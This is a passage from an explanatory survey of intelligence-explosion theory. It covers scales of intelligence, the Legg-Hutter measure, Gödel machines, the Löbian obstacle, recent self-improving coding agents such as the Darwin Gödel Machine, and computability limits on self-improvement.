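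Super-exponential growth is less robust to a change of scale. The logarithm of a double exponential is an ordinary exponential, and the logarithm of that is a straight line. Conversely, raising 10 to the power of each score turns a straight line into an exponential. So unless the growth is singular, "faster than exponential" means little for intelligence until someone has fixed the scale.

The growth exponent p changes too. If dA/dt = kA^p and B is A raised to a positive power m, then B follows an equation of the same form with the exponent

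1 + (p − 1)/m

An exponent of 2 for A becomes 1.5 for B if B is the square of A, and 3 if B is its square root. Both are still above 1, and a change of this kind never turns singular growth into a fizzle. But the exponent's distance from 1, which makes an explosion look near or remote, depends on the units. Taking a logarithm can change the kind of growth, because it turns an exponent of exactly 1 into 0.

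The order of the machines and the dates on which they arrive also stay the same under any rescaling that preserves order. "AI will be a hundred times more intelligent than people within six months" has no clear meaning without a scale of intelligence, but "Six months after matching the best human researchers, AI systems will finish in a day what takes a human team a year" does. Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as years of progress compressed into months. This definition mostly avoids the need for a scale because it compares how long the same advance takes with and without AI. A formal model meant to support or refute an intelligence explosion in this sense should therefore produce dates for recognisable achievements, not just a curve.

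### Infinities that come from the measure

When two measures are not similar, one may go to infinity while the other does nothing remarkable. Ord's example is the mean time between failures, a standard engineering measure of reliability. Suppose that a system's error rate on some kind of task falls from 4 per cent to 3, 2, 1 and finally 0 in successive years. The mean time between failures, counted in tasks, rises from 25 to 33, 50 and 100, and becomes infinite in year 4. These values are 25 times those in the singular column of the earlier table of five growth rules. Over the same years, the share of tasks completed without error rises in a straight line from 96 to 100 per cent.

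Physicists call an infinity like this a coordinate singularity. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 mathematical description of a black hole had one singularity at the centre and another at the event horizon, the boundary beyond which nothing returns. Physicists took decades to establish that only the one at the horizon came from the choice of coordinates.

Ord applies this to a widely used measure of AI progress, METR's time horizon. The horizon is the length of task that a system completes successfully half the time, measured by how long skilled people need to do it. It behaves somewhat like a mean time between failures. If a system has a constant 1 per cent chance of making an unrecoverable error in each hour's worth of work, its horizon is about 69 hours. If the chance is 0.1 per cent, the horizon is about 690 hours, and if it is zero, the horizon is infinite.

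According to Ord, an infinite horizon would mean that the system could do the kinds of task in the benchmark with perfect reliability and at any length. Without the assumption of a constant failure rate, it could mean only that success never falls below one half, however long the task. It would not show that the system was as intelligent as a human, since the system might still be poor at learning on the job, learning from few examples, or creative work, which the tasks don't test. Another system might also be far better at the same kind of work, solving harder problems with much less computing power. An infinite horizon would not send generation times towards zero either, because a time horizon measures how long a system can keep going, not how fast it works. METR could not observe an infinite horizon today, because its longest tasks take people 16 hours.

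Software with an infinite time horizon would still transform much of the economy, because it would never fail at routine professional computer work. But a steep rise in the time horizon is weaker evidence of runaway intelligence than it seems.

### A formula for intelligence

The best-known attempt to give intelligence one scale for every possible agent is that of Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They start from an informal definition, distilled from dozens of others, that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent here is anything that receives observations and rewards and responds with actions, and an environment is anything that supplies them, such as a game of chess or a maze. They then define the intelligence of an agent π as

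Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, which is defined to be at most 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Following Occam's razor, each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so an environment that needs 10 bits has a weight of about a thousandth and one that needs 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth. An agent therefore scores well by doing well in many environments, especially simple ones.

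Legg and Hutter try the formula on a few agents. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion, gets a very low score because it can only play chess. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward scores higher, and a version that remembers two steps back instead of one scores higher still. AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had defined earlier, has the maximum Υ. At each step, AIXI considers every environment consistent with what it has seen so far, weights each by its simplicity, works out all possible futures and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can compute K for every environment.

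AIXI ranks first by definition. As *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Jan Leike's doctoral thesis, points out, the formula scores an agent by its expected reward under a weighted mixture of environments, and AIXI is the agent that maximises this reward.

### Does a ceiling rule out an explosion?

*Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) examines whether a maximum level of intelligence would rule out an explosion, starting with worlds that consist of a single game. In a world of tic-tac-toe, perfect play is easy, so nobody can be more intelligent than a player who never loses, however fast computers become. Perfect play also exists in a world of chess, but finding it by searching every line to the end takes more computing than anyone could do in practice, so players can keep getting closer to the maximum without reaching it.

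Hutter supposes that the perfect chess program has intelligence 1 and that the best program at time t has intelligence t. Intelligence then rises steadily towards 1 without exploding. But if someone scores programs by 1/(1 − I), where I is the original measure, the score goes to infinity at time 1. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible and doubts that a real explosion would accompany this infinity. The same formula underlies the mean time between failures: if I is the share of tasks a system gets right, 1/(1 − I) is the average number of tasks per failure. Hutter had therefore described a coordinate singularity fourteen years before Ord used the term.

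Conversely, any scale without a limit can be squeezed into the range from 0 to 1, for instance by replacing A with A/(1 + A), and Υ has a ceiling because its definition caps the reward in each environment. The existence of a maximum is therefore no evidence about how much more than humans a machine could do. That depends on how far humans are from the ceiling in terms of things people care about. Hutter doubts that humans are near-optimal at achieving their goals but says he can't rule it out. He sees no good reason why they should be, since humans are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs more intelligent than worms, and the differences aren't only in speed.

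He adds that in a society of agents close to AIXI, a tiny lead in Υ might decide which of them survives or gains power, much as a split second can decide a race. The analogy is weak, as he admits, but it shows that a small numerical gain near a ceiling can have large consequences.

### Faster is not the same as smarter

Hutter also distinguishes a speed explosion, a rapid rise in computing power, from an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in intelligence far beyond the human level. He imagines a society of software minds in a simulated world and asks what extra computing power would do for them.

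- If it speeds up the minds and their world equally, the inhabitants notice nothing, except that the universe outside seems to slow down.
- If it speeds up only the minds, they can think longer about each observation, but they have less new information to think about.
- If it goes into adding more minds, each is as limited as before. The society as a whole might become more intelligent, as an ant colony seems to be compared with an ant, but how far this scales is unclear.

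He thinks an intelligence explosion is implausible if computing power is fixed, even with better algorithms. He offers little argument for this, yet fixed computing power with improving algorithms is the very case that models of self-sustaining acceleration describe.

The distinction is sound, but it matters less to someone outside the simulation. A research laboratory running a thousand times faster than a human one would do a thousand years of work in a year, even if none of its members became cleverer. Chalmers, who also refuses to count speed as intelligence, accepts that a limited gain in intelligence with a large gain in speed would produce at least some of the effects of an explosion. Υ does not account for speed, because agent and environment take turns and the environment waits for each move. An agent that needs a century for each move therefore scores the same as one that makes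 the same moves in a second each.

Legg and Hutter deliberately left efficiency out of their definition of intelligence. They argue that a rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a person would not be more intelligent than the person just because its brain is smaller. The omission is reasonable in a definition of intelligence, but a theory of takeoff built on that definition lacks the generation time, meaning how long each system takes to produce its successor, and the speed of takeoff depends on it.

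### How much rests on the reference machine

A more serious weakness of the formula is that the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language or, in the theory, on the "reference machine" that runs the programs. Changing the machine changes every length by at most a fixed number of bits, which hardly matters for many purposes. But Υ uses the length as an exponent, so a shift of 20 bits can multiply the weight of an environment by about a million. Legg and Hutter admitted that changing the machine could change which of two agents scores higher, but they expected little effect on highly intelligent agents if the machine was simple.

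Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved how large the effect can be. For any computable rule of behaviour, even always pressing the left button, there is a reference machine that gives most of the weight to a world which behaves normally while the agent follows the rule, but never gives any reward after the first deviation. Following the rule is close to the best that any agent can do on that machine. The choice of machine can therefore bring the score of any computable behaviour arbitrarily close to the maximum, and the score of an AIXI built for a different machine arbitrarily close to the minimum. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective" and that AIXI is a relative theory. Their conclusion carries some weight because Hutter is one of the measure's inventors.

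These machines are contrived, and an obvious remedy is to require a natural one, but no one has shown that a particular machine is the right one. Legg and Hutter suggested picking the machine with the fewest states. Hibbard, who had earlier shown that the choice of machine can bias the measure towards an arbitrary environment, mentions their suggestion in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014).

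Even with a sensible reference machine, Υ is a poor measure for detecting an intelligence explosion. According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but an agent's score depends almost completely on those at or below 100. An environment of 100 bits has a weight of less than 10⁻³⁰. Running a chip factory or a research programme seems certain to take a longer description than that, so an agent could go from hopeless to brilliant at either with almost no change in its score.

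Other common objections are weaker. The No Free Lunch theorem, which implies that no method beats any other on average over all problems, doesn't apply because it assumes that all problems count equally, while Υ gives more weight to simpler ones. Another objection is that a gigantic table of prepared answers could score highly without any real intelligence. Legg and Hutter reply that they would not care how it worked if it succeeded in a huge range of environments. That is the right attitude for a takeoff, since the effects depend on what the machine does.

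In practice nobody can calculate Υ, so *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) replaces it with an approximation for testing real agents. Such scores can't serve as the A in a growth equation until someone can show how they relate to success at AI research.

A different definition can reverse the conclusion. *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019) considers ideal machines that know mathematical truths, and concludes that, under its assumptions, no such machine could design a more intelligent one on its own. A machine that designed another would presumably know the other's code and know that what it asserts is true, so the designer could already work out whatever its creation knows. The paper allows for an exception when several machines collaborate on a design. The assumption about truth is doubtful for real AI, since engineers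 who train a neural network do not know that everything it will assert is true. The paper suggests that its argument may disprove an intelligence explosion, or at least severely limit it, but only its weaker claim that an explosion is "not a foregone conclusion" seems justified.

### Growth without a scale of intelligence

Chalmers avoids the difficulty by dropping intelligence from the argument. He needs only a capacity G that amplifies itself, so that systems with more G are at least proportionately better at creating systems with G, and another capacity H that people care about. G might be programming ability, and H might be some kind of reasoning. If people can create a system with more G than they have, then G explodes, absent defeaters. H explodes too, provided that for every level of H there is some level of G that guarantees it. If far superhuman H requires a thousandfold rise in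 G, and each generation has 10 per cent more G than the last, the process takes 73 generations.

The link between G and H still holds under any similar scale, because it doesn't depend on proportions. The self-amplification of G does, so the problem of scale remains, but it is easier to handle for one specific capacity than for intelligence in general. The drawback of this approach is that the link might fail. Chalmers accepts that programming ability might explode without bringing the ability to solve social problems or make peace. Ord has a similar worry about computing power. Much recent progress in AI has come from training on tasks where a program can check the answer, and even unlimited computing power might not make current systems good at tasks without such a check.

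Recent models mostly choose a quantity with a natural unit. In the work of Davidson and colleagues that Ord discusses, A is computational efficiency, the amount of AI labour that a given stock of chips can provide. If A doubles, the same hardware can run twice as many copies of the same worker, and these copies can be counted just as von Foerster counted people. Ord calls rapid growth in A a labour explosion and treats it as something of a lower bound, since the same systems could also work on becoming more intelligent. He adds that the modelling does not yet cover how intelligence itself would grow.

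## Can a program prove that its own changes are improvements?

In the growth equations, each round of self-modification is assumed to improve the system. But a real program that rewrites its own code can make itself slower or lose the ability to make further changes. One remedy is for the program to adopt a change only after proving mathematically that it is an improvement. A theory of such programs has existed since 2003 and includes an optimality theorem.

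### Schmidhuber's Gödel machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a program that can rewrite any part of itself, provided that it first finds a proof that the rewrite is useful. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how mathematical statements can refer to themselves. The initial software, p, contains a problem solver, which deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm, and a proof searcher. The machine works like this:

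1. The proof searcher starts from axioms in a formal language. They describe the hardware, the initial program p itself, the rewards and costs, whatever is known about the environment, and the usual rules of arithmetic and probability. They also define the utility u, typically the total reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life.
2. The searcher generates pairs, each consisting of a piece of code called *switchprog*, which could rewrite some or all of p, and a proof about that code.
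3. It looks for a proof of a "target theorem": that running *switchprog* at a time t has a higher utility than leaving p as it is. The time t lies slightly in the future, because checking and switching take time.
4. Once it has such a proof, the machine runs *switchprog*. The new code may replace everything in p, including the proof searcher.

In a small example from Schmidhuber, the initial problem solver needs a very long time to set itself up, while the environment gives a reward whenever the machine presses a lever. If the axioms are simple enough, there is a short proof that it is better to stop the set-up and start pressing the lever.

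### What the optimality theorem guarantees

Schmidhuber's theorem holds for any utility function that the formal language can express, provided the axioms are consistent. It states that whenever the machine changes itself because it has proved a target theorem, starting the new code immediately has higher utility than waiting for the proof searcher to produce an alternative later. Schmidhuber calls such a change globally optimal.

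The proof is short. If the machine doesn't switch, it keeps searching, so the utility of not switching already includes every better rewrite it might still find. If waiting had higher utility, the machine could not have proved the target theorem. It therefore never switches for a small gain when it would do better to wait for a larger one.

Strictly speaking, assuming consistency is not enough, because a consistent system can still prove false statements. The theorem requires axioms, including those about the outside world, that prove only true target theorems.

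More important for a takeoff, the theorem covers only the changes that the machine makes. A machine satisfies it even if it never finds a useful proof and runs its first program forever, or if its only rewrite saves a microsecond. Schmidhuber also allows a variant that requires only a proof that the change makes things no worse, and that machine could rewrite itself endlessly without gaining anything. In Ord's terms, the theorem sets no minimum gain or maximum generation time. "Globally optimal" also means optimal among the rewrites that this searcher might find, which could be a poor selection.

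Schmidhuber acknowledges other limits. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Even with unlimited computing power, the machine must ignore improvements whose value it can't prove, and in some contrived environments it can never prove a target theorem. (Nor does a proof of higher utility free a program from the general limits on what programs can decide, a distinction that *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) draws.) Schmidhuber replies that if no proof exists, humans can't do much either, but engineers routinely adopt unproved changes because they did well in tests.

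A second theorem limits how long the proof search can take. The initial searcher runs "proof techniques", which are programs that write proofs, and gives each technique w a share of the time, P(w), that falls exponentially with the length of w. If w would find a proof in f(k) steps, where k measures the difficulty of the task, the searcher needs at most a constant times f(k) steps. Computer scientists call this an optimal order of growth because the constant doesn't depend on k, but the constant is roughly 1/P(w). For a technique 100 bits long, that is about 10³⁰, so a proof that the technique would find in a millisecond could take the searcher 40 billion billion years. The machine may switch to a provably better way to search, but it has to use the slow initial searcher to find the proof that justifies the first switch.

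### Löb's theorem and the smarter successor

Schmidhuber adds that a proof of a target theorem automatically shows that the change is good for all the later self-changes it affects. To prove such a thing, the machine has to reason about proofs it has not yet found. The logician Martin Löb published a theorem in 1955 that applies to this kind of reasoning.

Let T be a formal system strong enough for arithmetic, and write □φ for "T proves φ". The formula □φ → φ then means that if T proves φ, φ is true. Löb showed that T can prove this formula only for statements φ that it can also prove outright.

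The theorem follows from Gödel's result that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. If T proves □φ → φ, then T with "not φ" added as an axiom proves that T does not prove φ. But if T does not prove φ, adding "not φ" cannot cause a contradiction, so the enlarged system has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's result, it must be inconsistent. "Not φ" therefore contradicts T, so T proves φ.

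In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff worked out what this means for self-improving agents. Suppose an agent, A₁, acts only when it has a proof in T that the action is safe. It is deciding whether to build a faster successor, A₀, that follows the same rule.

1. Before building A₀, A₁ must prove in T that whatever A₀ does will be safe.
2. A₁ can't work out in advance everything that A₀ will do, because A₀ will think faster or further. It knows only that A₀ will take an action b if A₀ has a proof in T that b is safe.
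3. So A₁ has to get from "T proves that b is safe" to "b is safe". For every action b that A₀ might take, T must prove □(b is safe) → b is safe.
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only if it already proves that b is safe.

A₁ could therefore approve A₀ without restriction only if T proved every possible action safe, including the disastrous ones, which would make its proofs worthless. The alternative is to confine A₀ to actions that A₁ has checked itself, which defeats the purpose of building something smarter. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle. An agent that can approve successors of its own kind is said to "tile" itself, a term that the online entry *Tiling Agents* explains.

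None of this makes A₀ dangerous. It follows the same rule as A₁, and an outsider who believes A₁'s proofs has every reason to believe A₀'s, but A₁ can't derive this inside T.

The obstacle also affects the Gödel machine. Schmidhuber suggests that it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is worth the small effort of making the change. But a faster searcher is useful mainly because it finds later rewrites sooner, and the machine has to assume that what it proves is true in order to prove that those rewrites will be worth having. The proof might still work if the benefit came from elsewhere, for example if the time saved were used by the problem solver.

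### Ways round the obstacle

The simplest way around the problem is a chain of theories. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, let T₁ be T₀ plus axioms stating that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ extend T₁ in the same way, and so on. An agent that reasons in T₁₀ can approve a successor that reasons in T₉, because it is vouching for a system other than its own. But each generation reasons in a weaker theory than its maker, and an agent that reasons in T₀ cannot approve any successor of this kind.

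This is unsatisfying as a theory of agents, but it only weakly limits a takeoff. Chalmers's induction may need only a hundred steps to reach superintelligence. A chain that starts at T with an index of 10¹⁰⁰ takes only a few more symbols to write down than one that starts at T₁₀, and it would not run out of steps during any takeoff.

Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, worked on the wider problem in 2014 and 2015. They called it Vingean reflection, after the writer Vernor Vinge, who had pointed out that nobody can predict exactly what a smarter mind will do. Anyone who could predict a chess champion's every move could play as well as the champion. An agent must therefore approve a smarter successor based on how the successor chooses its actions, without knowing what those actions will be.

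Fallenstein and Soares showed, in a model based on formal logic, that an agent's having too much trust in its future versions is as harmful as having too little. In the procrastination paradox, an agent must eventually press a button but may put it off until the next day. If it fully trusts tomorrow's version of itself to act only on sound proofs that someone will press the button, it can prove that waiting is fine. Each later version reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares offered partial solutions that avoid both failures, but no complete one.

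Another approach is to replace proof with probability. *Logical Induction* (2016), also from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes an algorithm that assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language and revises it as the algorithm runs for longer. The paper treats these probabilities as market prices, so a probability of 70 per cent is like a price of 70 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the statement is true. The main requirement is, roughly, that no trader whose strategy can be computed reasonably quickly can make unlimited profits at these prices while risking only a limited amount of money. An algorithm that meets this requirement is called a logical inductor, and over time it comes to have accurate beliefs about its own beliefs without running into the paradoxes of self-reference.

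Logical inductors also have a form of the self-trust that Löb's theorem denies to T. Very roughly, if a logical inductor supposes that it will later give a statement a probability above 90 per cent, its present probability for the statement under that supposition is already at least about 90 per cent. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains that this guarantee gives present beliefs only limited-precision access to future ones. Logical inductors trust the underlying process of deduction in a weaker, finitary sense.

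These results hold only in the long run, and nothing guarantees how good the beliefs are on a given day. The algorithm is computable but far too slow to use. It also produces only beliefs, so a designer would still need a rule for using them to decide which successors to build.

### Does an explosion need proof?

Neither Good's premises nor Chalmers's require a system to prove that its changes are improvements. Evolution produced human intelligence without proofs, and people have improved AI mostly by trial and error. The Löbian obstacle applies only to an agent that won't act without a proof, so it gives no general reason to expect recursive self-improvement to stall.

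The stronger case for proof is that rewrites could corrupt the system's goals. Suppose a system rewrites itself a billion times, with an independent risk of corruption each time. For a 90 per cent chance that its goals survive, the risk per rewrite must be no more than about one in ten billion, which no practical amount of testing could establish. An agent that cared about its goals might therefore not rewrite itself until it had something like a proof that they would survive. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants self-improvement to be safe, but it affects the speed of self-improvement only if the systems are that careful.

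Without proof, harmful changes could also build up until the system stops improving. Whether testing is good enough to prevent this is an empirical question, and since 2025 researchers have been able to study it on working systems.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) keeps Schmidhuber's idea of a program that rewrites itself but replaces the proof with a test. The program is a coding agent made up of a language model and a scaffold, the code that gives the model its instructions, tools and working routine. The agent rewrites only the scaffold. The tests come from the benchmarks SWE-bench, in which the agent must fix reported problems in real software, and Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages.

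The system keeps an archive of agents, which begins with a single simple one. Each round goes as follows:

1. A fixed rule picks a parent from the archive. It favours agents with high scores and few working offspring, but every agent short of a perfect score has some chance.
2. A separate model reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent carries out the proposal on its own code, which produces a child.
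4. The child attempts 10 tasks and, if it passes this first stage, another 50 or so. The most promising agents on SWE-bench attempt 200 in all.
5. The child joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20. Its score on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The changes included editing a few lines instead of overwriting whole files, and making several attempts at a task and picking the best. Zhang and colleagues also ran versions without certain parts of the design to find out which parts mattered. The Polyglot scores for these versions are for a subset of the tasks.

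| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Parent is always the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, only the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The third row matters most for an intelligence explosion, because in that version improved agents do none of the improving. It still achieved 19 of the full system's 30 points of gain on SWE-bench and 14 of its 24 on Polyglot. Recursion added the other 11 and 10 points. Spending also differed between the versions. A run of the full system on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while a run without self-improvement or without the archive cost about $10,000.

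The gains carried over unevenly to other models. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the original model, the improved scaffold raised the SWE-bench score from 19.0 to 59.5 per cent, but the scaffold that had evolved on Polyglot raised the Polyglot score only from 35.6 to 36.8 per cent.

Schmidhuber's machine is allowed to rewrite all its software. The Darwin Gödel Machine can't change its tests, the procedure that generates proposals, or the rules for keeping the archive and choosing parents. It also can't retrain its language model. Zhang and colleagues leave retraining to future work because of the computing it would take, and they acknowledge that the model's abilities limit what the system can achieve.

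### Do the gains compound?

The design assumes that an agent that is better at coding tasks is also better at improving itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that this does not always hold, much as Walsh had argued in general terms. Their system therefore judges an agent by how well its descendants perform. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports their proof that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true value of this measure would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine. In practice, the system has to estimate the value from the descendants it has tested so far.

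The latest system in this line bases each change on better evidence. In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) let an agent compare its records on several tasks, or compare its own attempt at a task with that of an agent from another branch. The language model again stayed unchanged. With only 24 rewrites, in about 40 hours on eight graphics processors, the score on 60 Polyglot tasks rose from 50.8 to about 93 per cent. The Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 77.9 per cent with the same budget. On 60 SWE-bench tasks the gain was smaller, from 68.3 to 78.3 per cent, or six more tasks. Liu and colleagues note that they could afford few independent runs.

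Jumps of this size don't show that progress is compounding. The Polyglot result leaves only four tasks unsolved, so almost nothing remains to gain on that test. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) shows formally that if a score cannot exceed 1, future gains can't add up to more than the distance from the present score to 1, so they must shrink towards zero. The argument is sound, but, as with Legg and Hutter's measure, a limit on the score isn't evidence of a limit on what the system can do. On the odds scale used earlier for chess, the Polyglot result is a rise from about even to 14 to 1.

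Their more informative claim is that if the frozen model limits what any scaffold can get out of it, rewriting the scaffold must eventually stop helping, and only a better model can raise the limit. They state the limit as an assumption, since nobody has measured one, but results from an earlier system are consistent with it. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports that SICA, a coding agent that edits its own code, went from 17 to 53 per cent on a sample of SWE-bench tasks. On hard reasoning questions, however, SICA's scaffold gave no gain over the bare model, according to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*.

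Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues at the software company OnCorps also had an agent revise its own solutions to 55 SWE-bench tasks over four rounds. The gain per round shrank towards zero, though the tasks still unsolved were also harder. In 401 real programming sessions, the amount of code changed fell steadily from one saved version to the next, but programmers who worked before AI tools existed show the same pattern. The levelling off is therefore real, but its cause is not yet known.

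A direct test of compounding would compare how much improvement the original improver and an improved one can each produce. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) came close to this test. It extended the Darwin Gödel Machine so that the system could also rewrite its procedure for making improvements. The extended system showed no visible advantage over the original in coding, but it did better in other fields. Agents that evolved on reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots built themselves tools such as a long-term memory and a record of which changes had worked.

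Zhang and colleagues then gave these agents a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, without letting them change their method of improvement any further. Within 50 rounds, the agents produced a grader that scored 0.63. Under the same conditions, the original agent typically produced one that scored zero. This gap somewhat overstates the difference, because the starting grader scored zero for failing to give its answers in the required format. Still, the evolved agents were clearly better at making improvements, and this skill carried over to a new field.

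The advantage did not keep growing. When Zhang and colleagues let both kinds of agent continue changing their methods for 200 rounds, the evolved ones reached 0.64 and the original ones 0.61, but the difference was not statistically significant. The evolved agents' score was barely higher than the 0.63 they had reached in 50 rounds with a fixed method. An existing grader designed by people scored 0.67. Zhang and colleagues write that their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement, and they list a frozen model, a fixed set of tasks and fixed evaluation rules among the limitations. None of these experiments tested the loop that most accounts of an intelligence explosion describe, in which a better agent helps to train a better model.

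## Do computability and information theory limit self-improvement?

The coding agents of 2025 and 2026 levelled off, and nobody has yet established why. Several writers argue that any self-improving program would eventually stall, because there are mathematical limits on what a program can find out about other programs and on how much information it can add to itself.

The theory behind these arguments begins with the Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936. It reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape, one square at a time, following a finite table of rules. Given enough time, it can carry out any calculation that an ordinary computer can. Results about Turing machines therefore apply to any AI system that runs on a computer, including one that rewrites its own code.

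### Can a program test its successor?

A self-improving program has to tell good successors from bad ones, and a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 seems to rule this out. Rice's theorem covers properties of what a program computes, not of how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has it.

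The proof uses the halting problem. Suppose a tester could always tell whether a program plays perfect chess. For any program Q, we can write a new program that runs Q and then, if Q stops, plays perfect chess. The new program plays perfect chess only if Q stops, so the tester could decide, for every Q, whether Q stops. Turing had shown that this is impossible.

In *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, a survey of possible obstacles, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy takes the theorem to mean that nobody can test an arbitrarily chosen program for a property such as being very intelligent. This is true only in the sense that no single test works for every program. A system looking for a better successor can ignore the programs it can't judge, just as a company can hire good people without being able to assess every applicant. It can also set a time limit. Whether a program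 solves 50 given tasks within an hour each is decidable, because running it for at most 50 hours gives the answer. The Darwin Gödel Machine chooses its agents by tests of this sort, and Yampolskiy accepts that programs designed for a specific goal avoid the problem.

He raises two further difficulties with testing. One is that a change usually brings losses as well as gains, so it may be unclear whether a system that is better at chess but worse at poker has improved. The other is that nobody knows how to test intelligence above the tester's own level. That is a problem for some abilities, but not for chess, where people can count a program's wins even if they could never beat it.

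### How much can a closed program add to itself?

A different argument uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string, which Legg and Hutter used to weight environments. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a one-line program prints it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the record would reproduce it.

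Mahoney (2008), in *Is there a model for RSI?*, asked for a model in which agents improve themselves without outside information on how to improve and without an outside test that selects among random changes. In the model he then proposed, as Yampolskiy describes it, a program's goal is a numerical score for its outputs, and the score keeps rising the longer the program runs. Given a special input, the program prints another program. It counts as self-improving if this starts an endless sequence in which each program does better than the one before.

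Each program in an endless sequence can do better at a goal than its predecessor without being more intelligent. For example, if the goal is to print large numbers, the first program could print its running time plus one, its successor the running time plus two, and so on.

Mahoney's main result limits the complexity of the nth program. Anyone who has the first program can reproduce the nth by running the first to get the second, running the second to get the third, and so on. The shortest description of the nth program is therefore no longer than the first program, a short instruction to repeat the process, and the number n combined. Writing down n takes about log₂ n bits, plus a few more to mark where the number ends. After a million rewrites, the total gain in complexity is at most about 30 bits (less than four typed characters) plus a small constant.

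Yampolskiy concludes that self-improvement could add very little knowledge in practice. This is right for facts about the outside world. A closed program that doesn't already contain the population of Lyon can't work it out, however often it rewrites itself.

A program's performance, however, can improve greatly while its Kolmogorov complexity barely rises. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, starting from the rules and random moves. After about four hours of training, it was stronger than Stockfish, then one of the best chess programs. Its neural network contained tens of millions of adjustable numbers. If all its random choices had come from a fixed formula, as they easily could, the trained network would follow entirely from the short training program and the number of training steps. That number was 700,000, which takes about 29 bits to specify. So the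 network could go from random to superhuman play while its Kolmogorov complexity rose by about 29 bits.

A better player can even be less complex than a worse one. A program that searches every line of play to the end would play perfect chess and needs only a page or so of code, but a description of one club player's habits and blunders could fill a book. The perfect program would take too long to move to be useful, but Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time. *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* makes the same reply to an online version of the argument: the successor may be no more complex than its predecessor, but that doesn't make it worse.

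The limit also applies only to closed programs. A system that reads a gigabyte of experimental results can gain up to eight billion bits from them. A closed system would run short of facts about the world long before it had tried every promising algorithm. It could still do a good deal of AI research, because testing a new learning algorithm often means running a program and seeing how well it does.

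### Powerful predictors must be complex

In one setting, greater ability does require greater complexity. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, considers predictors, which are programs that read a sequence of zeros and ones and guess each next symbol. A program must be able to generate the sequence, but the predictor has unlimited time, memory and data. It learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes.

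For every predictor, there is a sequence whose every term it predicts wrongly. A program can generate this sequence by running the predictor and outputting the opposite of each guess. That program is only a few lines longer than the predictor, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. A predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n must therefore have a complexity of at least about n. Legg also shows that predictors only slightly more complex than this can learn all of these sequences.

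Together with Mahoney's limit, this restricts performance. If a closed program starts with a complexity of a million bits, none of its first million successors can learn every sequence of complexity up to, say, 1,001,000 bits. Gaining the extra thousand bits would take something like 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rewrites.

The restriction has almost no practical effect, though, because the sequences that require a complex predictor are practically impossible to compute. Legg proves that one short predictor can learn every sequence for which some program produces the nth symbol within 2ⁿ steps, for all n beyond some point. For the hundredth symbol, that limit is about 10³⁰ steps, far more than any real source of data would need. The predictor works by trying every program of up to n bits before it guesses the next symbol. Mahoney cites Legg in *What would be the simplest system capable of recursive self improvement*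 and asks whether a simpler program could make up for its lack of knowledge with brute-force computation. Legg's proof shows that it could, but the guess after the hundredth symbol might take more than 10⁶⁰ steps. A useful successor would have to make good predictions with far less computation, and neither theorem limits how large that reduction can be.

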